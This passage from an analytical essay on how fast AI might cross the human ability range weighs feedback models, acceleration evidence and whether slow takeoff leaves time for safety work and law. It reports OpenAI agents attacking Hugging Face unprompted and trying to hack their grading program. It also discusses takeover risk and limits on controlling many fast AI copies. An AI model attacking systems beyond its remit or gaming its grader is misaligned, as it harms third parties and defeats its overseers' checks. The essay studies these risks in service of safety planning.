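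They estimate that people alone would need five years to improve an AI from the level of a median researcher at such a company to the level of its best, with an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. Greenblatt's figures give almost the same number. At his rate, that gap is 2.5 orders of magnitude, which would take 5.2 years to cross if algorithms improved threefold a year and compute didn't grow.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the same stretch to take about four to seven months with AI's help. Even in this forecast, one of the fastest that anyone has worked out in detail, AI does not cross the upper part of the human range in days. Fitting five years of research into a week would take a speed-up of about 260 times, which they expect only from an AI that is already far better than any human researcher.

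### How much a doubling of effort buys

Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation of the 19 years in the table starts from the assumption that the field will have put in about ten years of research by the time AI matches a median researcher. Five more years bring AI to the level of the best researchers, so total effort grows from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. The next step is twice as large on their scale of ability, which means multiplying the effort by 1.5 twice. That takes the total from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19 years.

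The same assumption determines whether the feedback gets stronger. A 1.5-fold increase in effort is about 0.6 doublings. If that increase makes AI research about five times faster, which is 2.3 doublings, the return is about four doublings of speed for each doubling of effort. A return above one means that improvements arrive faster and faster. But if people would need ten years to get from median to best, the effort doubles and the return falls to 2.3. Davidson estimated the return at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is therefore how long AI needs to cross the upper human range at human speed.

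Their estimates of the speed-up are no firmer. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the ways in which a superhuman coder would help, multiplied the effects together to get 5.8 times, and settled on five. The same method gave 417 times for an AI that matches the best researcher, which they thought was too high, so they used surveys to bring it down to 25. An error that large suggests the method is not much of a guide for the superhuman coder either.

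Some critics expect the slowest part of the work to limit how fast research can go overall. If collecting data from people takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research can't become more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that an AI with better taste would choose more valuable experiments, so each hour of the slow work would produce more.

### The later model

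In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced these guesses with a more detailed model that includes the speed at which AI crosses the human range as an explicit input. Lifland explains the reasoning in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The forecasters ask people at AI companies how much research taste varies from the median researcher to the best. They then look at how quickly AI has moved through the human range in other fields and assume it will do so at a similar speed in research taste.

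The model's test for runaway feedback compares two numbers. One, *m*, is how many OOMs research taste improves for each OOM of software efficiency, the ability a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute. The other, *β*, measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If taste is the only thing that improves,

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ (software efficiency)^(*m* − *β*)

Growth speeds up as software improves if *m* is larger than *β*, and slows down if *m* is smaller. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the announcement, gives the median settings in a footnote as 0.248 for *m* and 0.315 for *β*. With these settings, each doubling of research speed takes 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the one before, compared with about 0.7 times in the AI 2027 forecast. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference to its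 new estimate of how fast AI improves at research taste. One group of forecasters has thus already become less confident in a runaway because of the record of gradual crossings.

These settings can also be expressed in SDs. The model assumes that a researcher 3.1 SDs above the median gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment, so each SD multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5. An *m* of 0.248 is then equivalent to 1.35 SDs per OOM, close to Greenblatt's 1.2. The table shows how the feedback changes with that rate when the other settings stay the same.

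| SDs gained per OOM | Width of a six-SD range | Each doubling of research speed takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (Greenblatt) | 5.0 OOMs | 35% longer than the last |
| 1.35 (median setting) | 4.4 OOMs | 20% longer |
| 1.7 | 3.5 OOMs | the same time |
| 3.3 (50 IQ points) | 1.8 OOMs | 29% less time |

The width of the human range therefore affects more than the crossing time. If AI gains SDs quickly, it crosses the range quickly and its feedback is also more likely to run away. In this model, the tipping point is a width of about 3.5 OOMs, within the usual estimate of two to four. But the calculation assumes that research taste improves at the same rate as exam scores or IQ, which nobody has shown, and *β* is also uncertain.

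The model also assumes the shape of the curve. It extends the human pattern upwards, so an AI nine SDs above the median would find research ideas about 50 times as valuable as a median researcher's. One reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* had no idea whether this extrapolation was reasonable. The forecasters replied that the pattern seems to hold within the human range. In a survey of twelve people, an SD was worth about as much between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The forecasters also capped research taste at a level far above the human range.

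In 38% of the simulations, improvements in taste alone make successive doublings faster. In 17%, the effect is at least as strong as in AI 2027. The full model also accounts for more compute and better coding, so takeoff can be fast even when taste alone doesn't speed up successive doublings. Lifland told AXRP that his median time from the full automation of coding to superintelligence was two years, and his 80th percentile was about ten.

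He also said that hardly anyone has publicly studied how AI's research taste improves, although it is the most important input. A reader of the announcement was more optimistic about the evidence, and concluded from published experiments comparing AI and human research ideas that models about a year old were already roughly at the level of a doctoral student at a top institution. Running such tests on successive models would do more to settle the question than another survey of friends.

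### Has AI already sped up progress?

Capabilities have improved faster since 2024. In December 2025 Kokotajlo put the recent doubling time for the length of task that models can complete at about four months, and he saw a similar acceleration on other benchmarks. In the AI Futures Project's announcement, he leaned towards attributing the acceleration to growth in RL compute rather than to AI itself. Companies had begun to use far more compute for RL in 2024. They couldn't keep expanding it so quickly once it made up most of their training compute, so he expected progress to slow towards its earlier rate.

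A one-off gain from a new training method and the start of a runaway can look alike for a year or two. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tries to tell them apart by fitting eight curves to each set of data. Some are straight lines, one gives reasoning models their own trend, and others keep getting steeper. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks so that researchers can follow progress after individual tests become too easy, and reports that the method can detect rapid accelerations.

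The best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities rose by around 15 points a year between April 2024 and December 2025, about 90% faster than before. A later estimate puts the rise at 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. So the faster pace has lasted longer than Kokotajlo's explanation would suggest, but it has not kept increasing as a runaway would require. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, which doesn't rule out a smaller speed-up or a doubling that had only just begun.

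More direct evidence is becoming harder to collect. The best experiment would have some researchers work with AI and others without it. But Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, said that METR could no longer really measure the difference because nobody wanted to give up their AI.

Even if a reliable measurement showed that AI doubles researchers' speed today, progress would not stay at twice the old rate, because researchers would use up the easy ideas sooner. Lifland said that the first AI 2027 timelines model had mistakenly left this out. Correcting the mistake, along with lowering the estimate of how much AI helps before it can fully automate coding, delayed the median forecast for a superhuman coder by about two years. Other changes brought the total delay to about five years. Since then, the AI Futures Project has moved some of its dates earlier again, and Kokotajlo's median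 for the full automation of coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028. That forecast is about when the feedback becomes strong, not how fast AI improves afterwards.

The self-improvement reply is the easiest of the four to test. If AI did nearly all the research at a leading company, compute kept growing as before, and models still gained ability at today's rate, the reply would have failed. Progress that speeds up again, without a new source of compute or a new training method to explain it, would be strong evidence for it.

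### Below the weakest worker

The crossing may also be less advanced than contest results suggest. One participant in the 2025 discussion thought that in many professions AI couldn't yet do the whole job on its own as well as the worst people in the field, even though it might be better at most of the separate tasks. Therapy and tutoring seemed likely exceptions, since they are mostly conversation and don't require long stretches of independent computer work. By that standard, AI hadn't reached the bottom of the human range in many professions, and the years since GPT-4 weren't part of the crossing.

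Models have improved a good deal at long tasks since then, but it is hard to say how close they now are to the weakest employees. Lifland described METR's set of tasks as more or less saturated. Longer tasks cost more to build, and testers have to pay people to complete them for comparison. A reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* pointed out that nobody has clearly defined what it would mean for an AI to complete a three-year project. A person on such a project gets advice and corrections, and an AI might need more or less of this help.

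A late start could still lead to a quick crossing. Suppose that a job requires mathematics and persistence, and that people differ greatly in mathematics but little in persistence. An AI that is better than anyone at mathematics but loses track of its work after a day is less useful than the weakest employee. Once it can keep going for as long as a person, it may quickly pass the whole staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group expects something similar in measurements of task length. They argue that the doublings must eventually come faster, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an unlimited task length, which steady doubling would never reach. With steady doubling, Kokotajlo's model gives 2034 for the full automation of coding, five years later than with accelerating doublings.

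Long jobs probably require more than persistence, though. An employee also has to notice mistakes, judge what matters and deal with other people, and AI may acquire these abilities at different times. Its overall performance would then rise gradually through the human range. If AI could do months of work as well as the weakest employees but took several more years to match the best, that would be evidence against a quick crossing, even for someone who dismisses everything measured so far.

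## Would a crossing of a few years leave time to respond?

If AI went from the village idiot to Einstein in a week, it would go from being able to earn money to being able to do great harm in about the same time. Nobody could watch a moderately capable system misbehave, work out why and build the next one differently. Any safety method would have to work on very capable systems the first time, because there would be no chance to try it on intermediate ones. Many safety researchers' plans depend on improving their methods over several generations of models.

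The time between useful AI and dangerous AI need not equal the crossing time. An AI that is very good at breaking into computers could do a lot of damage while still mediocre at most other things. The danger may begin well before AI reaches Einstein's level, so people may get less warning than the crossing time implies.

### What fits into one to three years

Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3, or one major model about every five months. At that rate, a single company would release about two models during a one-year crossing and seven during a three-year one. Other companies would release more, though models released around the same time tend to have similar faults.

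A cycle of safety research is harder to time. Researchers have to find a fault, explain it and devise a remedy, and then a company has to train a new model using that remedy. If the research takes six months and the training another six, a one-year crossing leaves room for one cycle and a three-year crossing for three. These durations are guesses, and early models may be too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception. He compares research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

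Major laws take longer. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024, so a three-year crossing that began on the day of the proposal would have ended before the act was in force. The rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, about seven years after the proposal.

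Legislators can start before the danger arrives, but then they may not know what to regulate. The 2021 proposal came 19 months before ChatGPT and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations. Amodei describes the same problem in the United States in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It was unclear in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, he writes, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. But Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. He worries that even the measures now under way are at least a year behind.

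Narrower laws can pass faster. In 2025, California both introduced and passed SB 53, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. A state can therefore pass a disclosure law even during a one-year crossing, but a law as broad as the EU's would probably come too late unless work on it had begun years before.

None of this could happen if the crossing took a week. A company would have no time to release a second model, and the legislature might not be in session.

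### The response to the Hugging Face attack

Events in 2026 are an example of how quickly people respond. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Nobody had asked them to. They also tried to hack the program grading their work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
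| 26 August | METR publishes an independent investigation |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress |
| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 29 September | AI companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has delayed its next training run |

The investigation took about six weeks, and two leading companies changed their training plans within five months, well under even a one-year crossing. This is the strongest evidence so far against the warning claim, because people noticed a problem in a system that did limited damage and acted on it before a more dangerous system appeared. But most of the steps they took were voluntary, and an attack on another company is easier to notice than an AI that hides what it is doing.

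Amodei didn't find this reassuring. In his September essay, he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide. He wrote that the risk could fall greatly if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities and researchers used that time to work on alignment (making AI behave as people intend).

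The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX soon backed him. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, however, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The United States and China did agree to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

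### What an extra year would require

A slowdown that starts late has to be severe to gain even a year. Suppose current models need ten times more effective compute to reach a critical level of ability. At fifteenfold growth a year, developers would get there in about ten months, which is within Amodei's range of 6 to 12. To stretch that to 22 months and gain a year, they would have to limit growth to about 3.5-fold a year. Better algorithms alone provide threefold growth a year on the usual estimate, so companies would have to almost stop enlarging their training runs. To gain two years, they would have to limit growth to 2.2-fold a year, which would require slowing research on algorithms as well.

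Anthropic's announced steps are much smaller. It moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to include a longer waiting period of this kind, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

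In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The estimates are medians of very wide distributions.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later | 2 to 3 days until dangerous abilities |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
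| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |

A six-week wait delays progress by only a few days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. Even the longest waiting period gains less than half a year. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Anthropic is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

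Lifland and Amodei disagree partly about how long safety research takes. Lifland doesn't believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align AI far above human ability, even with AI's help. He thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. If he is right, a crossing of three or even five years is too short. Amodei's position implies that each year matters a great deal, which would make a three-year crossing far safer than a one-year crossing. Neither has measurements of how long the research takes to support his figure.

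The time available to respond may be shrinking. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

### Rivals a few months apart

Sceptics of fast takeoff also expect a slow crossing to leave several developers with similar systems. The gaps between companies make this plausible. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If AI crosses six standard deviations in three years, a company three months behind the leader is half a standard deviation behind. If the crossing takes a week, that company is still at the village idiot's level when the leader has passed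 Einstein. A slow crossing makes it less likely that one project gains overwhelming power, and gives others time to build defences with their own AI.

Close competition also makes it harder to slow down. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Amodei wants an extra year or two, which is longer than the American lead over China, so the United States could not slow down that much alone and expect to stay ahead. Lifland concludes that a long enough slowdown probably requires an international agreement. One critic of Anthropic puts the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 20% if the company has a three-month lead to spend on safety, and expects a much lower risk with a lead of two or three years.

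Whether the sceptics are right depends on which response is needed. A crossing of one to three years gives companies time to investigate an incident, repair a model and copy each other's precautions, but it leaves little time for rival governments to negotiate a treaty, especially if they start only after AI has alarmed them.

### Past the best human

People could still respond after AI reaches Einstein's level, but responding may become harder if AI keeps improving. Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best human in 2006. The best program's rating rose from 2,902 that year to 3,558 in July 2020, according to AI Impacts. That is a gain of 47 points a year, compared with about 43 a year while programs were crossing the human range. By the usual rating formula, Magnus Carlsen at his peak would score about two points in a hundred games against the 2020 program. This estimate is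 rough because people and programs seldom play each other in rated games.

Go programs improved even faster after passing the best players. Grace reports that the October 2017 version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the May version, which corresponds to a gain of about 360 rating points in five months. At the average pace of earlier decades, that gain would have taken more than four years. Neither game shows any sign that the best human's level of play is a natural limit.

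Language models might slow down there because they lack expert writing to imitate, and developers need more text as they use more compute. If compute grows fivefold each year and developers increase model size and data in proportion, they need about 2.2 times as much data each year, or 11 times as much after three years. Once human writing runs out, they have to generate better material with AI or collect it through experiments, and both can be expensive. One proponent of this view still guesses that AI could reach an IQ of 300 to 500 in the early 2030s, at least in mathematics and programming, although there is no good data for IQs above about 145.

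Go is evidence against a general slowdown, because the October 2017 version of AlphaGo learned only by playing against itself, without human games. Self-play worked because a program can tell who has won. Programs can also check mathematics and code, and whether a hacking attempt got into a system. A shortage of human data may therefore slow AI in literary or political judgement while it keeps improving at hacking, one of the skills that worry people most.

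Greenblatt thinks returns to further ability could also diminish steeply just above the human range, even though the best AI researchers are far more productive than the median ones. But AI can become harder to supervise without becoming much smarter, if more copies run at higher speeds. He guesses that when AI fully automates AI research, a company could run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, and that after six more orders of magnitude of effective compute, it could run 20 million copies at 200 times human speed. His median estimate is that this increase in compute would take one year. At 200 times human speed, each copy does nearly four years of thinking in a week.

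Greenblatt thinks people probably couldn't control such a system with methods like today's. He thinks developers might just be able to if they kept it to about four SDs above the human range, strictly limited its speed and number of copies, and used a great deal of human auditing and deliberate delays to give people time to react. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 likewise calls for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, with the first limit tied to whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.
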